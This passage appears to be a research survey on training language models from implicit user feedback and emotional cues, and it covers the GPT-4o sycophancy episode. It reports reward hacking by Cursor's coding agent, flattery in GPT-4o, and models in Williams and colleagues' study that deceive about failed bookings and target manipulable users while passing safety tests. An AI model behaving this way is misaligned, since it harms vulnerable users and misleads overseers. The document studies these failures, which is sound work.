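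The rate per message also doesn't show how many people send hearts. If every user gives a heart to 0.1% of messages, someone who receives 300 messages in a month has a 26% chance of sending at least one. If instead 2% of users give a heart to one message in 20 and everybody else never does, the overall rate is still 0.1%, but every heart in the training data comes from that 2%. The other 98% supply only examples that count as unloved. If a new model then raises the 2%'s rate from 5% of messages to 6.4%, a live test shows a 28% gain in hearts, whatever everyone else thinks of the change.

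Han and colleagues found that heart reactions cluster in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who uses the chatbot to check facts therefore probably has less influence on its tone than someone who uses it for company, though both get the same model.

If 2% of Meta AI's users reacted to its replies, they would still far outnumber the forty contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, but a large group can be as unrepresentative as a small one. LMArena's voters may be unrepresentative too, because visitors choose whether to vote. Giving each user equal weight would reduce the problem but would still leave out people who never react.

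### Correcting for silence

People rarely react to some kinds of response, even good ones. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this selection bias and illustrates it with copying. People often copy a good factual answer into a document, but they seldom copy a reply in an open conversation, however much they like it. A model that treats every uncopied response as a failure will learn to rate conversational replies as bad.

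Their method, ImplicitRM, makes two estimates for each response: p, the chance that the user likes it, and t, the chance that the user would act on a response of this kind. A copy requires both. An uncopied response could be one that the user liked but didn't act on, or one that the user disliked. The chance that the user liked it is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and copy half of the ones they like, while they like 80% of conversational replies and copy one in 20 of the ones they like. They then copy 30% of the factual answers and 4% of the replies, so the factual answers look much better in the raw data. By the formula, users liked 43% of the uncopied factual answers and 79% of the uncopied replies. If the model counts the copied responses and those shares of the uncopied ones as liked, it recovers the true rates of 60% and 80%.

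Because p and t aren't known in advance, the method starts with rough estimates. Throughout training, it uses them to divide up the uncopied responses and updates both estimates from the result.

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets of rated responses by hiding the ratings and simulating reactions to some of the good responses. The table shows how much of the variation in the true ratings each method explained, where 1 means all of it.

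| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM with t held fixed | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

They also fine-tuned a small language model on the safety scores. With ImplicitRM, the model responded safely to 93% of the harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 84% when training treated silence as dislike.

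These results are weaker evidence about live products than they look, because the users' reactions were simulated. The chance of a reaction depended on the response's rating and on random removal, so the simulation did not reproduce the difference between factual answers and conversation that motivates the method. In the tests, 10% to 90% of good responses also drew a reaction, a far larger share than receives hearts.

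Separating p from t is a more fundamental problem. A 30% copying rate could equally come from users who like 60% of answers and copy half of those, or from users who like half and copy 60% of those. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that it has estimated this split correctly.

The method also corrects only for which responses draw reactions, because its estimates depend on the prompt and the response, not on the user. If 2% of users send all the hearts, it cannot detect this.

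### What other products count

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another team at Meta, describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tested five signals from users: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They kept only thumbs-up and continued conversations, and used them only to help select example responses for training. The main reward still came from trained annotators, because users' signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering.

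The team tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both how often people used the characters and how much they used them, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. The exception, version 12, barely changed how often people used the characters and reduced how much they used them by 2.9%, although the reward model trained on users' conversations had preferred its responses to the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Its responses also contained far more emojis. The team now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning that the model is exploiting errors in the reward model.

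Nie and colleagues also provide some of the clearest evidence that ratings go out of date. A reward model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in that month's batch, but only 56–58% in the next three batches. The annotators' guidelines had barely changed, so the likely causes are new versions of the chatbot and new kinds of conversation. Each time the team added the latest batch to the training data, accuracy on that batch returned to 72–74%.

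Reactions to computer code may be more informative than hearts. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding agent on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In live tests, the agent's edits remained in the user's code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor had earlier used the same approach for a model that suggests code as the programmer types. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

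A programmer who keeps an edit has usually found it useful, so kept edits reflect what a developer wants better than a heart does. But the agent could still hack the reward. Cursor's system originally discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues found both problems and changed the reward.

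### Learning from what users write next

Users who never press a rating button can still give feedback through their replies. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again and gave feedback, for example by asking for more detail. Only 1.25% contained praise. Retries with feedback are therefore more than 200 times as common in WildChat as hearts are on Meta AI, though the products differ.

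Jin and colleagues turn these conversations into training data in two ways. In the first, a language model revises the unsatisfactory response to address the user's complaint, and DPO trains on the pair, with the revision as the preferred response. In the second, which covers requests that drew no complaint, the model writes 64 responses, and a published reward model scores them with a written summary of that user's past conversations in its prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the pair. Both methods also include the summary in the training prompt, so the model learns to use such summaries.

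The researchers tested the results on later conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 compared each new response with ChatGPT's original one, judging from that user's perspective.

| Model | Preferred to the original response |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 32.5% |
| Trained with a reward model that ignores the user | 47.9% |
| Trained on revisions | 52.0% |
| Trained on revisions, with the user's summary in the prompt | 54.9% |

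Training of any kind produced most of the gain, as in PRISM-X, and knowledge of the user added a few points. Ten recruited participants also preferred each of the two trained models to the original Llama more than 70% of the time, but they were judging other people's conversations.

Users' complaints helped little without filtering. Training on all the revisions raised the score by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points after the researchers removed low-quality examples, including any revision that a conventional reward model scored below the original response. The method is meant to replace hired raters' preferences, but it still relies on a conventional reward model to filter users' complaints.

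Training on a few interactions from each of 1,268 people also gave better results than training on the same amount of data from ten people. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used 186,000 instances of feedback from WildChat and likewise found that more users gave a stronger reward model. Both results are consistent with the theorem by Barreto and colleagues, which favours many raters over many ratings from each.

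Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, learn from replies without a reward model or a revised response. After the user replies, they give the same language model the original request again, this time with the reply added, and calculate how likely it would now be to write each word of its first response. The training signal for each word is

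log[probability with the user's reply / probability without it]

In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.4 and would give it 0.05 after reading the complaint. The signal is log(0.05/0.4), or about −2.1, so training makes the comma, and the unwanted words after it, less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its signal is +0.18. When the user's next message is about something else, such as a sum, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing.

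Training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 real WildChat conversations raised its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general responses, from 49.3 to 51.9. Its scores for following instructions and for knowledge rose by about a point. These conversations came from a subset that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised the AlpacaEval score by only 1.4 points and slightly lowered the score on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

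The same method can train a separate model for one person. With a simulated user who liked concise, casual, beginner-level responses, the adapted model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 interactions, the model quickly reversed its behaviour. But another language model wrote the user's replies and judged the results, and a real person may close the window instead of complaining.

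Most of these methods produce one model for everyone:

| Work | Source of feedback | What adapts | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Real users | One model for everyone | Real users, live |
| Nie and colleagues | Annotators and real users | One model for everyone | Real users, live |
| Jackson and colleagues | Real users | One model for everyone | Real users, live |
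| Jin and colleagues | Real users' stored conversations | One model that reads a summary of each user | An AI judge and ten participants |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, general test | Real users' stored conversations | One model for everyone | Standard benchmarks |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, personal test | Simulated users | A model for one user | AI judges |

The live tests therefore show that a company can learn from its users as a group, but they provide little evidence about individual adaptation. They also measure what users did, and in PRISM-X what people did often differed from what they said they preferred.

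### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

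OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributed the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

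Han and colleagues saw something similar when giving hearts more weight lowered helpfulness. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't say how much weight each signal had, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings. The company also found that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety tests, had staff try the model, and tested it live on a small number of users. The automated tests looked good, but none of the ones required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the live test liked it.

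The live test was a poor safeguard against this error. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, and the update had trained the model partly on those same ratings. People who reward flattery in training will also reward it in a short test, so it looks like an improvement.

Press reports suggest that OpenAI had a clearer warning than its own account implies. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated New York Times investigation, four employees said that users preferred one candidate, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. If the press reports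 are right, OpenAI needed to give its testers' judgement more weight as well as measure sycophancy.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when live tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training.

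It also promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities, arguing that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users. That would help people who disliked the flattery but not those who liked it, whom the flattery may harm most. The Decoder reports that the restored version had problems with sycophancy too. Even so, some users grew strongly attached to GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate it as they faced its loss in February 2026.

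### Users who are easily influenced

The GPT-4o update affected everyone, so the problem soon became obvious. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a case that would be harder to notice, in which only a few users reward harmful behaviour.

The researchers began with Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly fine-tuned it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which suits this kind of feedback because it learns from single responses marked good or bad. They set up 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

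| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky act | Advice that led to a pleasant experience at first | To leave out the dangers |
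| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users were easily influenced and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and treated everyone else properly. In the main experiments, the users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target these users without those hints.

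The choice game in which individual adaptation always helps also explains this result. If sound advice pleases 98% of users, a model can please everyone by recognising the other 2% and encouraging them instead. The mathematics is the same whether the minority wants bulleted lists or approval for taking drugs, because the feedback records only that the user was pleased.

Williams and colleagues tried mixing examples from standard safety datasets into the training data throughout training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell little, while the model's scores on safety tests improved, so it looked safer than it was. They also tried having GPT-4o-mini filter out conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming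 success, but the model learned instead to discourage people from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

Standard tests also missed much of the problem. Training on users who all rewarded harm often left scores for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged. When only 2% of users were easily influenced, the scores were the same as before training. The researchers recommend examining conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

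The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in a real product. The researchers chose settings where they expected harmful responses and wrote the simulated users to reward them. They acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. They did not run the experiment on real people, partly for ethical reasons. Their argument depends on only a small share of real users rewarding harmful responses. That is plausible given how users received the GPT-4o update, but nobody has measured the share.

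The results also show an advantage of hired raters. With hired raters, a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its response, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Memory and personalisation weaken this protection if the developer also trains on users' reactions.

Live tests like those at Meta and OpenAI compare averages, so in the therapy example they would favour the harmful model by two percentage points. Hands-on testing might miss the harm too. OpenAI's expert testers could feel that the GPT-4o update was slightly off because it changed the model for them as well. If it had affected only one user in 50, most of the testers would have seen no change.

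## Experiments with emotional cues and other involuntary signals

Most of the time, people don't press a heart or a thumbs-up, but their faces and voices react involuntarily. The psychologist Alan Cowen has proposed training language models on those reactions. He explained the idea in a December 2023 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Hume CEO Alan Cowen on Creating Emotionally Aware AI*. At the time he ran Hume AI, a company that sells software for measuring facial and vocal expression.

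Cowen argues that RLHF "doesn't scale". He proposes having people talk to the model on video and using their reactions as reinforcement, within minutes or, for regular users, over days. The model would learn to give answers that leave people satisfied instead of frustrated, and advice that improves their lives. He distinguishes happiness, which he defines as positive emotion in the moment, from well-being, which also includes how satisfied people are when they reflect on their lives. He wants models to rank well-being above every other goal, including the user's request. A model asked to fill someone's bank account would have to predict how each way of doing so would affect that person and others, and reject the harmful ones. He regards this as the solution to aligning AI with human interests.

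The main attraction of involuntary signals is that they could cover more people, since users seldom send hearts but nearly everyone's face moves. They would still miss the many people who type or keep the camera off, and PRISM-X participants found physical reactions the least acceptable source of information about themselves. Cowen left Hume in January 2026 to join Google DeepMind with several Hume engineers, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026).

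### From a frown to a training signal

Suppose a tenant on a video call asks an assistant whether a landlord may keep a deposit. The assistant says yes, because the tenant missed the deadline for disputing it, and the tenant frowns.

The system first has to detect the frown. Hume's software usually samples about three video frames a second and scores each one for expressions such as anger, amusement and awe. It can insert symbols for these scores among the words of a transcript, and a language model trained on the result learns which words tend to bring on which expressions.

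The system then has to determine what caused the frown. The tenant may be reacting to the assistant's answer, to the landlord, or to a message that has just arrived on their phone. A simple rule is to attribute any reaction in the few seconds after an answer to that answer, but people react at different speeds and sometimes in anticipation.

The reward could be the change in the estimated chance that the answer was good. Suppose 70% of the assistant's answers serve the user well, and people frown after 20% of the good answers and 40% of the poor ones. By Bayes' rule, a frown lowers the chance that this answer was good from 70% to 54%, for a reward of −0.16. If the tenant had not frowned, the chance would have risen to 76%, for a reward of 0.06.

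Finally, the developer uses the reward to update either the shared model or this user's settings. If the model was equally likely to give this blunt answer or a gentler one, a training step of size one lowers the chance of the blunt answer from 50% to 48%. In a shared model, that change also affects the next tenant who asks. Lowering a stored weight for bluntness in this user's settings would affect nobody else, but the developer would then have frowns from only one user instead of thousands.

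In this example the answer was correct and the tenant needed to hear it, yet the model became less likely to give it.

### Sentiment and laughter in typed conversation

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) looked for emotional cues in what people typed. They put more than 40 chatbots online, stored 14,232 exchanges, and calculated rewards from them afterwards. They rewarded positive sentiment, shifts from negative to positive sentiment, longer conversations, more words from the user, and laughter, which they measured by counting each "ha". They also rewarded chatbot replies that were close in meaning to the user's message or asked a question.

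They trained new chatbots on the stored conversations, with a penalty for differing too much from the original language model, similar to the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Then 90 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, chatted with the new chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including fluency and empathy. The table gives the total score out of 35 for chatbots that were each trained on a single reward.

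| Reward | Total rating |
|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 15.4 ± 1.5 |
| Asking questions | 14.7 ± 1.6 |
| Words from the user | 13.7 ± 1.4 |
| Shift from negative to positive sentiment | 13.6 ± 1.6 |
| Conversation length | 13.6 ± 1.8 |
| Users' upvotes and downvotes | 13.0 ± 1.7 |
| Laughter | 13.0 ± 1.6 |
| Similar meaning | 12.4 ± 1.8 |

Jaques and colleagues conclude that sentiment is a more scalable signal than votes, because users voted too rarely to provide enough training data. The ranges for the two overlap, though, so the ranking is uncertain. The trained chatbots drew more of the rewarded reactions than the original language model, but their quality ratings were no better. The researchers think their rewards don't fully capture what makes a good conversation.

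Chatbots trained without the penalty learned shortcuts. One asked a question in every turn and always wrote the longest reply allowed, much of it nonsense. Chatbots trained with the penalty wrote plausible English and became more polite, cheerful and supportive.

### Faces in games and robot tasks

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used faces as the only signal in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that gained six points for picking up a passenger, lost one for hitting a roadblock and lost five for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid the participants in proportion to the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care how it did. The participants knew only that the researchers were recording their reactions.

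Software extracted head movements and facial muscle activity from the video. The researchers then trained a neural network to use a few moments of this data to predict which of the three events had just happened. The network ranked the events better than chance on recordings it had not seen.

The more demanding test used ten new people. The taxi started with no information about which objects were valuable and inferred this from the watcher's face while driving. With nine of the ten it scored better than a taxi driving at random, and with seven it settled on a ranking of the objects that led to the best driving. The same network also ranked eight performances by a robot that sorted rubbish, a task outside its training data. Pooled across 14 watchers, this ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.70 with the true one.

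This result shows transfer to unseen users only in how faces react. Everyone wanted the taxi to pick up passengers because the researchers paid them for it, so the experiment doesn't test whether a system can learn from faces that two people want different things, which individual adaptation requires. The participants also sat alone in a quiet room and watched only the screen. Cui and colleagues warn that their system can't tell whether a reaction concerns the machine, so it would learn the wrong thing from a distracted user.

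In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, taught a program to play a version of Super Mario by pressing keys to mark its moves as good or bad. The researchers told some of them that the program would also learn from their facial expressions, but it learned only from the keys, because reading faces accurately in real time in a museum was too difficult.

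Later, the researchers trained a network on recordings of 498 visitors to predict from a person's face which key they were pressing. In a simulation, a program could learn the game from these predictions alone. The network was more accurate for visitors who thought their faces counted, because they exaggerated their expressions. Competition between players also made faces more expressive. The most useful facial signals were therefore partly deliberate, and so closer to explicit feedback than to involuntary reactions.

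### Mouse and eye movements

Where people look and how they use the mouse also reveal some of what they think. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded both while people read chatbot answers. Their dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 question-and-answer sessions with 59 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker chose a Wikipedia topic they knew a little about and asked at least three questions. They compared two models' answers side by side in about half of the sessions and judged one answer at a time in the rest. The website recorded the mouse position and used the webcam to estimate where the person was looking ten times a second.

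The researchers summarised these recordings as features, such as how far into an answer the person read and how long they spent on it. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, used these features to predict which answer the person preferred. The researchers used the predictions to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10, and the last column shows the gain over the same models before this training.

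| Source of preferences | Correct predictions | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Text length and gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Text length and mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
| Text length, gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' own stated choices | – | 0.11 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only the text, correctly guessed the worker's choice 53% of the time. The answers all came from strong models and rarely had obvious errors, so it was hard to tell from the text which one a person would like.

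The 64% accuracy is probably a little too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%. The mouse is informative largely because people have to move it to scroll through long answers, so its movements reflect how far they read. Gaze helped more with short answers.

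In the last column, training on predicted preferences beat training on the workers' stated ones, but the two used different training methods, so this doesn't show that the mouse reveals preferences better than the person can state them. The method used for the predictions gave more weight to the confident ones, while the stated choices had no confidence level. The researchers also had people judge 30 answers from one of the models. The people scored it 0.38 points higher after training on the mouse and gaze predictions and 0.41 lower after training on the text-only predictions, while the AI judge gave both the same gain of 0.47.

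IFLLM was meant to avoid costly annotation, but its 59 workers are again a small pool of raters. Before the researchers removed unreliable participants, 27 people had done 80% of the tasks. The researchers split the data into training and test sets by comparison, so most of the test probably measured prediction for raters who were also in the training data. They also tried telling the random forest which of the five most active workers was reading. This didn't help, so they used one model for everyone, although people's reading habits differed sharply. Some read steadily to the end, some went back over what they had read, and some barely read the answer.

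The random forest also can't score an answer that nobody has read, so a company would have to record users again as they read the answers from each new version of the model.

### Simulated reactions and inferred personalities

Some researchers use a language model to produce the reactions. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Listening to the Echo* for conversations in which a chatbot supports someone in distress. They argue that fixed scoring rules reward stock phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that", which look empathetic but leave the person unmoved.

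In their method, RAPO, GPT-4o first reads stored support conversations and picks out the turns that changed how the person felt. For each turn, the model being trained writes several possible replies. A simulated user with a set personality and mood reacts to each reply, and another model compares the reactions, ranks the replies and writes a criticism of each. Reinforcement learning then favours the higher-ranked replies. The model being trained also learns word by word from the user's reaction to the worst reply and the criticism of it, as in the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues.

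RAPO produced small gains on EmoHarbor, a test that scores emotional support from 1 to 5. It raised one model from 2.10 to 2.27, another from 2.59 to 2.67 and a third from 2.99 to 3.04. Ye and colleagues report that the first model scored 12.4% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered its score from 2.10 to 2.02. GPT-5 scored 3.83 without any of this training. The reactions in RAPO are also text generated by a model, not involuntary signals from people, and PRISM-X found that GPT-4o was a poor stand-in for particular people.

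*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) aims to adapt a companion chatbot to individual users. The researchers point out that a reply may seem intrusive to an avoidant person but natural to a more expressive one, and that raters judging empathy on someone else's behalf drift towards their own preferences. They therefore have Gemini 2.5 Pro infer the user's personality, preferences and sensitivities from the conversation, and write and grade replies from that user's point of view. The person who originally labelled each conversation checks the inferences. The resulting data train a reward model, which is used to train the chatbot. The cues all come from text, and the main evidence that the chatbot became more empathetic comes from a test the developers designed themselves.

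| Work | Signal | Who supplied it | What adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | Sentiment, laughter and length in typed messages | Real users | One chatbot for everyone |
| Cui and colleagues | Face and head movements | People watching a game or robot | The taxi learns from each watcher, but reads all faces the same way |
| Li and colleagues | Facial expressions | Museum visitors | One way of reading faces for everyone |
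| Chang and colleagues | Mouse and eye movements | 59 paid workers | One reward model for everyone |
| Ye and colleagues | Replies to the chatbot | Simulated users | One chatbot for everyone |
| Zhang and colleagues | Personality inferred from text | Annotators and simulated users | Replies depend on the inferred personality |

Li and colleagues also describe two earlier robots that adapted to individual children using their facial expressions. One was a tutor that spent two months in preschool classrooms with 34 children. It combined measures of how engaged each child looked and how positive their expression was into a reward, which it used to learn what kinds of encouragement worked for that child. The other played chess with children and tracked whether their mood improved after each of its attempts at empathy. Both robots chose from a short list of behaviours, so they could learn which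 worked best from a few reactions. A language model can answer in vastly more ways, and one person's face provides too little information to compare them all.

### Whether an expression shows what someone feels

All methods that use faces assume that an expression reveals a person's feelings, or at least their opinion of what just happened. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues challenged this in a 2019 review of research on facial expressions. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but that this varies a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals. A scowl can also express other emotions, or none, as when someone is concentrating.

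Cui and colleagues ran a small, direct test of how well people can read facial reactions. Before training their network, six of them watched recordings of the 17 participants' faces beside a version of the taxi game that hid what the objects were, and tried to work out which objects were good and which were bad. On average, they put 60% of the pairs of objects in the right order, where guessing would get 50%, even though they were attentive and the participants had money at stake. The best of the six got 78% and was the only one clearly better than chance. One did worse than chance.

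Cowen answers the cultural objection with Hume's surveys. The company recruited hundreds of thousands of people in many countries to react to things, act out expressions, talk to one another, and describe their own and others' expressions and feelings. It assigned the tasks at random so that software trained on the results would not, for example, associate an expression with women just because women appear more often in certain kinds of video. Cowen reports that about 80% of the variation in how people label expressions is common to all the cultures studied, after allowing for disagreement between individual raters. Labels such as anger, fear and amusement were more consistent across cultures than ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant a face looked. The expression that Americans mostly call awe was among the exceptions.

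This supports the claim that different cultures read faces in similar ways, but it leaves two problems for training. One is that averages hide disagreement between individuals. If 60% of people in every country call a certain face angry and 40% call it determined, every country has the same average, but two people chosen at random agree only 52% of the time. Cowen says that ratings differ more between people within a country than between countries.

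The other problem is that observers can agree on a label for a face without knowing what the person felt. Hume's software gives a face the word an observer would choose on seeing it in isolation, and Cowen accepts that this word may be wrong for the situation. He also says that people in the UK and East Asia show big smiles less readily than Americans do, so a company needs separate models for customer-service calls in different cultures. A chatbot that learned from everyone's smiles without correcting for this difference would undervalue whatever the less expressive users liked.

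The same applies to individuals. If the tenant in the earlier example frowns whenever they concentrate, whether the answer is good or bad, the frown carries no information about the answer and the right reward is zero. A system that reads everyone in the same way would still give −0.16. Fixing this would take examples of that person's expressions after good and bad answers, and someone would have to label the answers. The user would have to give explicit feedback again, at least at the start.

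Hume AI's later position also returns to human raters. In *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt*, the company argues that the reward for training a voice assistant should come from a large body of audio labelled by diverse human raters, because people's perception is the only available standard for whether a tone of voice was appropriate. It calls this reward signal the scarcest asset in training voice AI. The question of how well raters' judgments transfer to the target users therefore applies to voice as well as to written answers.

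### When a pleasant answer is the wrong one

Even a perfect emotion detector would not have helped the tenant, who was unhappy because the news was bad. Suppose tenants frown at half of the correct answers that contain bad news and at one in ten false reassurances. Training a model to avoid frowns will then favour false reassurance, and detecting frowns more accurately will only make this happen faster.

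The closest experimental evidence comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had a model rewrite the chatbot's replies to be warmer while keeping the content, and fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the result. They then compared each warm model with its original on questions with verifiable answers.

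| Test | Extra errors in the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After allowing for differences between tests and models, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference to the gap. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. The warm models were also more likely to agree with users' mistakes. When the user stated a false belief, such as that the Earth is flat, their error rates were 11 points higher than the original models'.

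Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, and refused harmful requests just as often. Their replies were shorter, but this accounted for little of the gap in accuracy. Fine-tuning three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same conversations left their accuracy similar or better. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, also reports that asking two models to be warm in a system prompt raised errors by up to 14 points when the user held a wrong belief. This effect was weaker and less consistent than with fine-tuning.

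The experiment did not use preference-based fine-tuning or users' reactions, so it is only indirect evidence about Cowen's proposal. It did not test whether training on emotional cues makes models warmer. Jaques and colleagues' chatbots, though small by today's standards, became more cheerful and supportive, and Meta's also became more cheerful after training on hearts. If training on faces and voices also made a model warmer, its accuracy might fall most for sad users, the people a system that responds to emotion should help most.

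Cowen would reply that the goal is long-term well-being, not a smile. But well-being is a slow and noisy signal. If a piece of good advice raised someone's mood the next day by a twentieth of its normal day-to-day variation, a company would need about 6,300 conversations with the advice and 6,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A product with millions of users could collect these quickly, but one person having one conversation a day would need 34 years. Long-term well-being could therefore help to train a shared model, but it would hardly help a company learn what suits a particular user.

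Cowen accepts that a proper test of a model's effect on well-being would take years. He suggests that models first learn from existing records of human interaction to predict how an action will affect someone, and then keep learning in use. Existing records can mislead a model because nobody assigned the actions at random. People comfort friends who are having a bad week, so a model could wrongly learn that comfort makes the following week worse. Random assignment in a live product would avoid this, but the company would have to give some users advice it expected to be worse for them.

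Hume's later article proposes a different safeguard, separate rewards for emotional quality and for completing the task, so that a model can't make up for neglecting one by doing well on the other. Meta also had separate rewards, but it added them together, so a gain in hearts could make up for a loss of helpfulness. A stricter version would require a minimum level of accuracy regardless of warmth.

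### EU rules on emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act regulates some of these methods. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face or voice. Sentiment in typed messages is not biometric, so the chatbots in *Echo-N1* and in Jaques and colleagues' study would fall outside the definition. The European Commission's guidelines of 20 July (2026) include a section on emotion recognition systems.

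| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that a system is reading their emotions | 2 August 2026 |
| Further duties for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

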